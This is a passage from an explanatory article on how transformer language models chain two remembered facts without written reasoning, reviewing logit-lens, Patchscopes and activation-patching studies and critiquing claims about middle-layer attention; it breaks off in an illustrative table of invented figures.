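# How attention and feed-forward layers handle the intermediate fact in two-hop recall

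## What does a two-hop question ask of a transformer?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. During training it learns many facts that it can later reproduce. For example, a capable model continues "The author of *Misery* is" with "Stephen King". A two-hop question requires chaining two such facts. The prompt "The nationality of the author of *Misery* is" does not mention King, so a model that answers it by recall has to get from the novel to King and then from King to the United States.

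A model that writes out its reasoning can state the name in its text and then answer an ordinary question about King. Without the written step, the name can appear only in the network's internal activations, if it appears at all. Researchers have tried to find where it appears, which components produce it and which use it. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attributed the leading role to attention modules in the middle layers. Judging that claim requires knowing what a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can do in a single pass over a prompt.

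### The two facts and the two positions

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. The running example joins (*Misery*, author, Stephen King) to (Stephen King, nationality, United States). The object of the first fact is the subject of the second, so in symbols the two facts are (s1, r1, o1) and (o1, r2, o2). The prompt includes s1, r1 and r2 but not o1, the bridge entity. Some papers call o1 the implicit result.

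Two positions in the prompt matter most. The bridge position is the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, "the author of *Misery*". The answer position is the last token of the whole prompt, here "is", where the model predicts the next token. In this wording, "nationality" comes before the bridge position, so information about the second relation is already available there. The last token of the title ends both the name of the novel and the description of King.

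### What one layer does

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-2-7B, one of the two models that Li and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At each token position, layer l computes

h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

The hidden state h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is the output of the layer's attention module, and m_l is the output of its feed-forward layer. Both modules add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the answer position by an output matrix W_u to give every token in the vocabulary a score. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

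The attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and earlier ones only. The comparisons yield weights that sum to one. The head then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions and writes a transformed version of it into the residual stream.

The feed-forward layer has no such access. It takes the vector at one position, expands it, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it back to the original size:

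m_l = σ((a_l + h_(l-1)) W_up) W_down

Attention is the only module that passes information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, so anything the answer needs from elsewhere in the prompt has to come through attention. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) add in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a head can draw on other positions only at its own depth. If King is first retrieved at the bridge position in layer 20, no attention module before layer 21 can pass that information to another position.

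This leaves a handful of routes for the *Misery* prompt. The layers at the bridge position may recall King from the title and the relation "author", after which attention copies King, in some form, to the answer position and later layers recall his nationality there. The layers at the bridge position may instead recall both King and his nationality, in which case attention copies only the United States to the answer position. Or attention may bring information about *Misery* to the answer position, where both recalls then take place. The architecture requires attention to move information between positions on every route, so evidence that attention matters in the middle of the network does not show which module recalled King, or which one recalled his nationality.

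### Reading and patching hidden states

The cheapest way to look for King inside the network is the logit lens. Researchers take a hidden state from a middle layer, apply W_u to it as though it came from the last layer, and see which tokens score highly. Li and colleagues compute

p = softmax(h_l W_u)

and average the probabilities of all the tokens that make up the target name. Other groups look at the first token only, which causes trouble with pairs such as "United Kingdom" and "United States". The method rests on the idea that all layers write into one shared space. Beckmann and Queloz cite in its favour that the readings change gradually from layer to layer instead of jumping about. Even so the reading is an approximation, and Geva and colleagues warn that it is worst in the early layers. A high score for "King" shows that the hidden state leans towards the name, but later layers may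 make no use of it. A low score is weaker evidence still, because the network may hold the entity in a form that W_u does not pick up.

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words. Researchers copy a hidden state from the two-hop prompt, insert it at a chosen token of a second prompt designed to elicit a description, and let the model continue. If the continuation names Stephen King, the inserted vector held enough information to identify him. This method can produce a whole name or phrase, while the logit lens gives scores for single tokens. However, the remaining layers of the second run also process the inserted vector. They might turn a vector that held only "the author of *Misery*" into "Stephen King", so a success does not prove that the original run had already identified him.

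Neither method tests whether an activation makes any difference to the answer. For this there is activation patching: researchers take an activation from one run of the model, put it in place of its counterpart in another run and measure the change in the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, devised a version with three runs, causal tracing. In the clean run the model receives the prompt as it stands. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which usually spoils the answer. The third run repeats the corrupted one, except that they restore a single activation to its clean value. The indirect effect of that activation is

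IE = P(o | corrupted, activation restored) − P(o | corrupted)

where o is the correct answer. A large indirect effect shows that the activation carries something the answer depends on. It does not reveal what that something is, and the figure depends on the choice of the two runs. Small effects are hard to interpret, since another part of the network may supply the same information by a different path.

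### How a model recalls a single fact

Most accounts of two-hop recall build on an account of one-hop recall that comes largely from experiments on GPT models. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. When they tested the two types of layer separately at that token, the effect of the feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention had a larger effect at the end of the prompt.

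A further test supports this division. Meng and colleagues restored hidden states again, but froze the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, as expected if those layers act through the feed-forward layers above them. Freezing attention in the same way caused no comparable loss. They hypothesized that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject, and attention in the high layers copies the result to the prompt's last token.

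They also inserted new facts by rewriting the weights of a single feed-forward layer. On a benchmark of 10,000 records, this raised the rate at which GPT-2 XL gave the new answer from 22.2% to 99.8%. According to Geva and colleagues, Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that edits also succeed at places other than those where tracing locates the fact. An edit can apparently work in a layer where the model did not store the fact, so the success of these edits is weaker evidence about location than it looks.

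Geva and colleagues studied how information reaches the last position in two models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

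Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's last token holds by the time attention draws on it. They projected its hidden state onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of such tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero reduced the share by about 88% in GPT-2, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. This suggests that the feed-forward layers add many associated facts to the subject's last token before any particular one is needed. Geva and colleagues attribute more of this process to the early layers than Meng and colleagues did.

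It was mostly attention that picked out the relevant fact. At least one attention update at the last position had the eventual answer as its top token in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. Copying alone does not explain this, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state before attention brought it to the top. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights themselves map the subject to the answer. Attention modules can therefore supply part of a fact as well as move it, so the division in which feed-forward layers store facts and attention moves them is too simple. This makes it harder to tell what an important attention module is doing in a two-hop question.

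*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on 17 models, with 100 prompts for each. GPT and LLaMA models followed the known pattern. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in a DeepSeek model of the same size built on Qwen, the large indirect effects at the subject's last token came from early attention instead, most of all in the fourth layer. Yet when Choe and colleagues put corrupted attention outputs back into those layers, the effect hardly shrank. They think this method failed to suppress attention, and report that a blunter test, setting module outputs to zero over five layers, again pointed to attention. The disagreement could also mean that these models can do without those attention outputs. Early attention also has to gather the pieces of a name at its last token, so a large effect there doesn't necessarily mean that the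 fact is stored in attention weights. Results from GPT-2 or LLaMA may therefore not carry over to Qwen.

The other qualification is that recall may involve several mechanisms. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarize recent studies in which mechanisms at the subject, the relation and the last position each contribute to the answer. Their experiments on three LLaMA models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, are consistent with this. A linear classifier distinguished five relations with about 90% accuracy using the contributions of individual attention heads just before the answer. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifier used only what the heads had drawn from the last token of the first-named entity.

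The standard account is difficult to apply to two-hop recall. In "The nationality of Stephen King is", the early feed-forward layers can start enriching the representation at the token "King" immediately. The two-hop prompt has no such token, so a vector representing King forms only partway through the network, after some of the layers that would have enriched it.

### MQuAKE and the compositionality gap

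Much of the work on two-hop recall takes its questions from MQuAKE, a dataset that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023 to test knowledge editing by checking whether a model with one changed fact also changes the answers that depend on it. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 two-hop items from it. Each item holds four wordings of the two-hop question (one of them a sentence to complete), two wordings for each of the single facts, and the intermediate and final answers. The single-fact questions make the dataset useful here because researchers can use them to exclude cases in which the model lacked one of the facts. The wordings vary in quality. One wording for the running example, "Which writer's country of citizenship is the same as the author of *Misery*?", asks for a writer, although the expected answer is a country.

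In 2023, Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both single-fact questions correctly. They put the gap at about 40%. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later studies found that these failures vary widely between domains and settings, which casts doubt on how robust the successes are.

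A right answer does not prove that the model went through the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appeared in the same training texts, a model may link them directly, or it may guess a frequent country. They therefore exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. A model may also have linked *Misery* directly to the United States. Shortcuts can also produce wrong answers. When asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, LLaMA-2-7B answered Italy, but the dataset's answer is England.

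Testing a model on invented facts rules out the possibility that it saw the subject and answer linked in its training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other came from ordinary training. The successes are good evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the steps, while the failures show that knowing both facts is not always enough.

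Larger models do better, but by less than one might expect. Early in 2026, Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on a new set of questions about natural facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and still beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

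The latest figures come from *ImplicitHop* (October 2026). With reasoning switched off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37–64% of two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, although they knew every fact involved. On questions with four or more hops, they answered at most 12%. Their failure rate on two-hop questions was therefore 36–63%, a range that includes the 40% that Press and colleagues found. The question sets differ, so comparing these results doesn't show whether models have improved, but the gap between knowing facts and combining them has plainly not closed. Nearly all the experiments on mechanism use far smaller models, which often get most two-hop questions wrong.

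### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The questions above require the model to recall facts from its weights, but a prompt can also supply the facts: "Stephen King wrote *Misery*. Stephen King is American. What is the nationality of the author of *Misery*?" The model then only has to find and link the two statements. Both tasks are called two-hop reasoning, but models perform very differently on them. In *ImplicitHop*, when the prompt gave the facts under invented names among 16 decoy chains, the three model families answered questions of up to three hops correctly at least 94% of the time.

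Such high scores depend on the model and the form of the task. On synthetic graphs, the same three families named a node's direct neighbour 99–100% of the time but a node two steps away only 9–40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. The models tested had up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, scoring about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were included with the facts. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could link two statements in a prompt without distracting text but fell back to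 guessing when the prompt also contained a second, irrelevant chain.

The mechanism also differs when the facts are in the prompt. Guo and colleagues trained a small three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on prompts that contained five chains of two links. For several hundred training steps it guessed among the possible end points, and after about 800 steps it abruptly learned to pick the right one. In the trained network, the first layer copies each item's predecessor onto it, the second brings the bridge entity to the last position, and the third uses the bridge entity to find the end of the chain. Switching off every feed-forward layer left accuracy almost unchanged. This is expected when the prompt contains all the facts, because the network only has to move information between positions. The result is therefore not evidence that attention is enough for the *Misery*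 prompt, where both facts must come from the weights.

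## Does the intermediate fact appear in the middle layers, and does the answer depend on it?

If King's name appears in a hidden state halfway through the network, earlier layers must have recalled it from the weights. But the name might not affect the answer, so researchers have altered the hidden states as well as reading them.

### The name at the answer position

Li and colleagues applied the logit lens to the answer position at every layer, using their 1,000 two-hop items from MQuAKE. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average score of the bridge entity rises, peaks in the middle layers and then falls. The average score of the final answer also rises and falls, but peaks later. On the *Misery* prompt, "Stephen King" would typically reach its highest score in an earlier layer than "United States".

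The curves are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the plot shows the layer where each name peaks but not how probable the name is there. A bridge entity that never rose above a probability of 0.1% could produce the same curve as one that reached 50%. The pattern is also harder to see in OpenAlpaca-3B, the smaller of the two models, with 26 layers, because the bridge entity peaks in different middle layers for different questions and averaging flattens the peaks.

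Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found the same order in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used only MQuAKE facts that GPT-J could recall without being shown any examples. At the answer position, their curves, which they also rescaled, peak in layers 15–17 for the bridge entity and layers 21–24 for the answer.

Both groups also took readings from the matching one-hop prompt, "The nationality of Stephen King is", with different results. In LLaMA-2-7B, the name again peaks at the answer position before the answer does, although the prompt already contains it. In GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear peak for the name before the answer began to rise. They conclude that a model doesn't need to gather the name at the last token when the prompt states it. The two models may work differently. But Li and colleagues treat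 the one-hop run as the standard for a successful two-hop run, which would be doubtful for GPT-J.

### The name at the bridge position

King's name at the answer position may be a copy of something the network worked out earlier and elsewhere. The obvious place to look is the bridge position. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) proposes scoring this position by the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses Patchscopes instead.

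They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped every prompt for which a model gave the right answer without the title ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of *Imagine* is"). For each of six models, they drew two samples of 172 to 656 prompts, one of prompts the model answered correctly and one of prompts it got wrong although it could recall each fact on its own.

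For each prompt, they took the hidden state at the bridge position from every layer and used it to replace the hidden state of "x" in a second prompt. The second prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with "x" as a placeholder. They tried this at every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations each time. If any continuation named the bridge entity, John Lennon in the Lennon example, they counted it as present in the original hidden state. They did the same at the answer position, looking for both Lennon and Ono.

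The table gives their results for correctly answered prompts. Each cell shows the share of prompts in which they could read the entity and the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity at bridge position | Bridge entity at answer position | Answer at answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
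| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at the bridge position in an earlier layer than either entity appears at the answer position. This fits the route in which early layers recall King at the end of the description and attention then carries that information to the end of the prompt. But in LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the answer first appears at the answer position in an earlier layer than the bridge entity. Each average covers only the prompts in which the entity was readable, so the columns describe partly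 different prompts and small gaps mean little. These figures therefore do not establish that the answer position holds King first and his nationality second.

The test is lenient because it makes nearly a hundred attempts to decode the right name from each hidden state in a 32-layer model, and one success is enough. Even so, Patchscopes did not find the bridge entity at the bridge position in 25–54% of the prompts that the models answered correctly. It may have missed the entity, or the model may have reached the answer some other way.

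The two reading methods also give different depths for the bridge entity. When Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to LLaMA 2 13B, many of their successes came from early layers, where the bridge entity is not yet among the top tokens of the logit lens. When they took the hidden state from a late layer, they succeeded almost only by inserting it after the final layer, which amounts to a logit-lens reading. A second run can therefore recover a name well before that name dominates the output scores. Because Patchscopes results show where the entity first becomes readable and logit-lens results show where its score peaks, the layer numbers from the two methods shouldn't be compared too closely.

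### How failed questions go wrong

Li and colleagues studied two-hop questions that LLaMA-2-7B answered wrongly even though it had answered both single-fact questions correctly. They sorted the wrong answers into three types and reported the share of each type in 200 two-hop examples.

The most common type, at 36%, is incomplete reasoning, in which the model stops at the bridge entity. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, it answered "France" instead of Emmanuel Macron. Another 15% are distortions, in which the answer is of the right kind but has no visible connection with the bridge entity. Asked for the nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love", the model answered British or Italian, although the performer, Donna Summer, was American.

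There are two kinds of hasty answers. In 14% of the examples, the model gave an answer close to the right one, such as Los Angeles or New York for the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated. In 12%, it appears to have skipped the bridge entity, as when it answered "Italy" to the question about Giorgio Chinaglia's sport. The remaining 23% of the examples fit none of these descriptions.

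They then compared the logit-lens curves for these four questions with those for their one-hop counterparts. In the Donna Summer question, her name never rises above the level it would have if all 32,000 vocabulary tokens were equally likely. "France" does rise in the middle layers of the ORLAN question, but less than it does in "The head of state of France is". "United States" emerges only at the last layer of the "Work from Home" question, so no later layer can use it. In the Chinaglia question, "association football" rises only weakly, while the curve for "Italy" closely resembles the one for "the home country of Giorgio Chinaglia". They attribute all these errors to the bridge entity emerging too weakly, too late or not at all.

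That is a lot to rest on four curves. It is also an odd description of the largest group. A model that answers "France" has evidently worked out the country, and what it failed to do was move on to the president. If the hasty answers of the "Los Angeles" kind belong here too, as Li and colleagues believe, then the first fact was available in about half of the examples. (An American pop song might also lead a model straight to Los Angeles, without any thought of the country.)

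Biran and colleagues, using larger samples, also traced the failures mainly to the second hop. They could read the bridge entity at the bridge position in 41–78% of the failed prompts and 46–75% of the successful ones, depending on the model. But they could read the correct answer at the answer position in only 33–65% of the failed prompts, compared with 71–86% of the successful ones.

"Hopping Too Late" suggests that models may fail because they recall the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. The paper tests this by copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones. The average layer at which the bridge entity first appeared gives the explanation only modest support. In four of the six models, this layer was later in failed prompts than in successful ones, by between 0.2 layers (LLaMA 2 7B) and 3 layers (LLaMA 3 8B). In LLaMA 2 13B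 and Pythia 6.9B, it was slightly earlier.

### Erasing the bridge entity

To test whether the model uses the bridge entity's name, Li and colleagues altered the hidden state at the answer position so that the name's tokens scored lowest in the vocabulary. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

The method works backwards from the scores. Let v = h_l W_u be the scores that the logit lens gives at layer l. The target scores v* are

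v*[j] = min(v) if token j is part of the name, and v*[j] = v[j] otherwise

The experiment then needs a hidden state that would produce v*. For LLaMA-2-7B, that means 32,000 equations in only 4,096 unknowns, which in general have no exact solution. The pseudo-inverse of W_u provides the closest fit in the least-squares sense:

h*_l = h_l + (v* − v) W_uᵀ (W_u W_uᵀ)⁻¹

The effect at layer l is the resulting drop in the probability of the final answer o2 at the output:

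E_l = P(o2) − P(o2 | h_l replaced by h*_l)

Because v* differs from v only at the tokens of the name, the edit shifts the hidden state along just a few directions, one for each of those tokens. Any information about King in other directions is unchanged, so a null result would not have shown that the answer is independent of King. A positive result is more informative, provided that the edit did not accidentally remove part of the answer.

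Such an accident is possible because the fit is inexact and the output vectors of related words overlap, so removing "France" could easily disturb "Macron". Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the edit had lowered the answer's score at the edited layer and, if so, added the difference back. In a similar experiment on GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues moved the hidden state along the output vector of the bridge entity's token, then along that of the answer's token, adjusting the second step to keep the answer's probability at that layer unchanged. Any drop in the answer's probability at the output must then come from what the later layers do with the altered state.

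Erasing the name in layers 15–20 lowered the probability of the answer in LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, and erasing it in layers 17–19 did the same in GPT-J. Zhang and colleagues also erased King's name from the one-hop prompt and found no notable effect beyond the input layer, so in GPT-J the answer seems to depend on the name at this position only when the model has to infer it.

The LLaMA-2-7B result agrees well with the Patchscopes readings for the same model, where the bridge entity reached the answer position at layer 15.3 on average. In GPT-J, the effect begins just as the logit-lens peak for the name ends. One possible reason is that when the experiment erases the name at layer 15, attention in the next few layers can copy it again from the bridge position. By about layer 17, attention may no longer copy it again.

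As a control, both groups erased tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, which had almost no effect at any layer. This shows that not every edit of this form harms the answer. However, the control doesn't match the size of the edit, which depends on how far the token's score has to fall. The bridge entity has a high score in exactly the layers of interest, while a random token usually doesn't, so erasing the bridge entity disturbs the hidden state more. A stricter control would erase another name that also scores highly there, such as a different American novelist.

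The figure in which Li and colleagues present the result has a further problem. For each question, they set all negative effects, where erasing the name made the answer more probable, to zero. They then rescaled that question's effects across the layers so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. Finally, they averaged the rescaled effects over the questions.

Suppose that erasing the name at layer 17 lowers the probability of the answer by 20 percentage points for one question and by 0.02 points for another. If these are the largest effects for each question, both contribute a value of 1 at that layer. A bright band in layers 15–20 therefore shows where the largest effects tend to fall, but not how much they lower the probability of the answer. Zhang and colleagues also set negative effects to zero in their figure. This adds a bias, because random fluctuations around zero no longer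 cancel out. Such fluctuations would spread over all layers, though, so they can't explain a band in the middle of the network.

The experiments show where the name matters, but not how much. They still narrow down the routes that information could take through the *Misery* prompt. If LLaMA-2-7B always recalled both King and his nationality at the bridge position and copied only "United States" to the end, erasing King at the answer position should make no difference. So at least some of the time, King's name is present at the answer position and the later layers use it. The erasure doesn't show which module brought it there, because the edit acts on the whole residual stream.

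### When the answer comes before the bridge entity

In the results so far, King appears first and his nationality afterwards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order does not hold in general. They suspected that it was largely due to the use of short, template-based questions, so they applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with two, three and four hops. They studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using only questions for which the model got the full question and every single fact right. For Llama 3 8B, this left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions. For GPT-J, only 42 four-hop questions remained.

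They compared the layer at which the first bridge entity becomes readable with the layer at which the final answer does. The bridge entity is read at the last token of the subject ("Misery" in the running example), and the answer at the end of the question. If each hop needs the result of the one before, the bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer. The table gives the average layers without any filtering. The last column shows how often the answer became readable at a strictly earlier layer than the bridge entity in Llama 3 8B, among questions for which both were readable.

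| Hops | GPT-J: bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3 8B: bridge entity | Llama 3 8B: answer | Llama 3 8B: answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the answer becomes readable before the intermediate fact. On average, this happens only in Llama 3 8B and only with four hops. The average gap is 1.4 layers, but it shrinks to 0.2 under one of their two filters for unreliable output. In GPT-J, the intermediate fact becomes readable first on average, regardless of the number of hops tested.

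They report no inversion for two-hop questions, which is true on average but not for every question. In Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared before the bridge entity in 37.2% of the 258 two-hop questions that they could compare (95% confidence interval 31.5–43.3%). So either the model reaches a sizeable minority of two-hop answers without first resolving the bridge entity, or the measurements are noisy enough to reverse the order in more than a third of cases.

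At the last token of four-hop questions, the entities appear in exactly the reverse of their logical order. In Llama 3 8B, the three bridge entities first appear there at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1 on average, and the answer at layer 4.2. GPT-J shows the same reversal over a narrower range, from layer 13.0 down to 9.5. This needn't contradict a sequential account, because the model uses the last token to predict the answer. If it works through the early hops at the subject token, there is little need to bring every bridge entity to the last one.

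Noise is a serious concern with these numbers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes can produce more or less random text from shallow-layer hidden states, and that this text often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. Many MQuAKE questions have a country, a capital or a continent as their answer, whereas the first bridge entity may be a little-known person. The measure worsens the problem because it records the earliest layer at which a name appears. Random text will hardly ever name an obscure novelist, but a single chance mention of "Europe" at layer 3 is enough to place the answer there.

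They tried to deal with this by measuring how similar each generated text was to the original question and discarding the least similar 90%, either over the whole dataset or separately for each question. The inversion in Llama 3 8B persisted under both filters. But similarity to the question is a poor test for luck, because a question about a continent resembles the sentence "Europe is a continent" even if the hidden state had nothing to do with Europe. Counting how often an equally common but wrong answer appears at the same layers would be more informative.

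Even when Patchscopes yields a correct answer, the second run's remaining layers may have computed it, which is a general weakness of the method. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined several methods that describe activations in words, including Patchscopes. For some tasks, the describing model could have obtained everything in the descriptions from the input text alone. Similarly, a layer 4 state at the end of a four-hop question may hold little more than the gist of the question, and the original run might not reach the answer until much later layers.

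### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues extend Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall to whole chains of facts. In that account, shallow feed-forward layers recall information broadly, and attention then selects from it. In Liu and colleagues' view, a model does not work through a chain one hop at a time.

Recall happens in two directions. At the subject token, it proceeds "vertically", with each layer adding entities from further along the chain. It also proceeds "horizontally", from token to token, as the accumulated context makes certain entities more likely. By the end of the *Misery* prompt, the words "nationality" and "author" and the title might already favour "United States" before any layer has produced King's name. They compare this early leaning to human intuition, in that it can tip the final choice without being part of the step-by-step derivation. To express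 the idea, they write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes π:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_π P(π | prompt) P(answer | π, prompt)

They distinguish two routes, the hop-by-hop chain and direct recall of the answer, and group all others together. On this view, the sequential order other researchers observed is only the most probable route, and a shortcut occurs when direct recall determines the answer.

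The equation holds for any model, since it only divides a probability into cases. To be informative, it needs an estimate of how much probability each route contributes, which the experiments do not provide. The account is consistent with Yao and colleagues' 2024 finding that models could still answer some multi-hop questions after losing the first fact, which is hard to explain if recall is strictly sequential.

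Liu and colleagues also explain failure differently. In questions that the models got wrong despite knowing every fact, they found entities from the later hops less often in the shallow layers, above all at the last token. In the deep layers, the answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities. They infer that the model recalls too little of the later facts and that attention then extracts too little of the information present. As in the failed prompts of Biran and colleagues, the clearest shortfall is in the later facts. The first hop was missing mainly where the model had also failed a single-fact question.

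To see which modules the answer depends on, they reversed the usual form of causal tracing. They started from a clean run and replaced a single activation with its counterpart from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. The effect of position i and layer l is

IE(i, l) = P_clean(o) − P_patched(o)

where o is the correct answer. They argue that the standard version, which restores one clean activation in a corrupted run, disrupts the whole chain from the start and so obscures what later positions contribute. They applied the test to hidden states, feed-forward outputs and attention outputs, at the subject token and at the last five tokens of the question.

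In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations lowered the probability of the answer more at the last tokens than at the subject token, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacing them had a far larger effect at the subject token than at the last tokens. Replacing attention outputs at the last token in deep layers also had clear effects, which again grew with the number of hops.

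Liu and colleagues interpret the GPT-J result as evidence that early recall of later facts at the last token influences the choice of answer, though they call this a hypothesis. The noise affects only the subject, so the clean and corrupted activations at the last token differ in everything that has reached that token from the subject, which could be the answer, the bridge entity or, more simply, the identity of the novel. A large effect in a shallow layer therefore shows that some information about *Misery* has arrived early and that the answer depends on it, but not that a later fact has been recalled. The effect of deep attention is also ambiguous, since those modules could be carrying either "Stephen King" or "United States".

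## Which modules matter when their outputs are swapped between questions?

Erasing King's name from the residual stream lowers the probability of the right answer, but it does not show which module put the name there. To find out, Li and colleagues copied module outputs from a question the model could answer into a two-hop question it had failed. Much of their evidence for middle-layer attention comes from this experiment.

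### How the swap works

Li and colleagues paired each recipient prompt with a donor prompt. The recipient is a two-hop prompt that the model got wrong although it could recall both facts, such as "The nationality of the author of *Misery* is". The donor names the bridge entity instead, as in "The nationality of Stephen King is". They ran both prompts and stored the output of every attention module and feed-forward layer. They then reran the two-hop prompt, replaced an output with its counterpart from the donor run, let the later layers compute as usual and recorded the probability of the answer o2.

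They did this at two positions. At the answer position, the output at the donor's final "is" replaces the output at the recipient's. At the bridge position, the output at the last token of "Stephen King" replaces the output at the last token of "the author of *Misery*". The indirect effect of a swap is

IE = P(o2 | two-hop prompt, output replaced) − P(o2 | two-hop prompt)

The average indirect effect is the mean of these values over all questions. Meng and colleagues made their model fail by adding noise to the subject, whereas here the model fails on an intact prompt and the swapped-in outputs come from a different sentence.

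The published figure differs from this definition in two ways. Li and colleagues replaced the outputs of six neighbouring layers together instead of one output at a time, although they write that two layers were enough to locate the important modules. They also rescaled each question's effects before averaging, so that the largest gain became 1 and the largest loss −1.

To illustrate the rescaling with invented numbers, suppose "United States" has a probability of 4% on the *Misery* prompt, and copying attention outputs around layer 18 at the answer position raises it to 24%. The indirect effect is 20 percentage points. For a second question, the corresponding probability starts at 0.2%, and no swap raises it above 0.4%. If the table contains each question's largest gain and loss, the averages are as follows.

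| Output copied (all figures invented) | *Misery* question | Second question | Mean change | Mean after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, answer position, layer 18 | 24% (+20 points) | 0.3% (+0.1) | +10.05 points | 0.75 |
| Feed-forward, answer position, layer 20 | 9% (+5 points) | 0.4% (+0.2) | +2.6 points | 0.63 |
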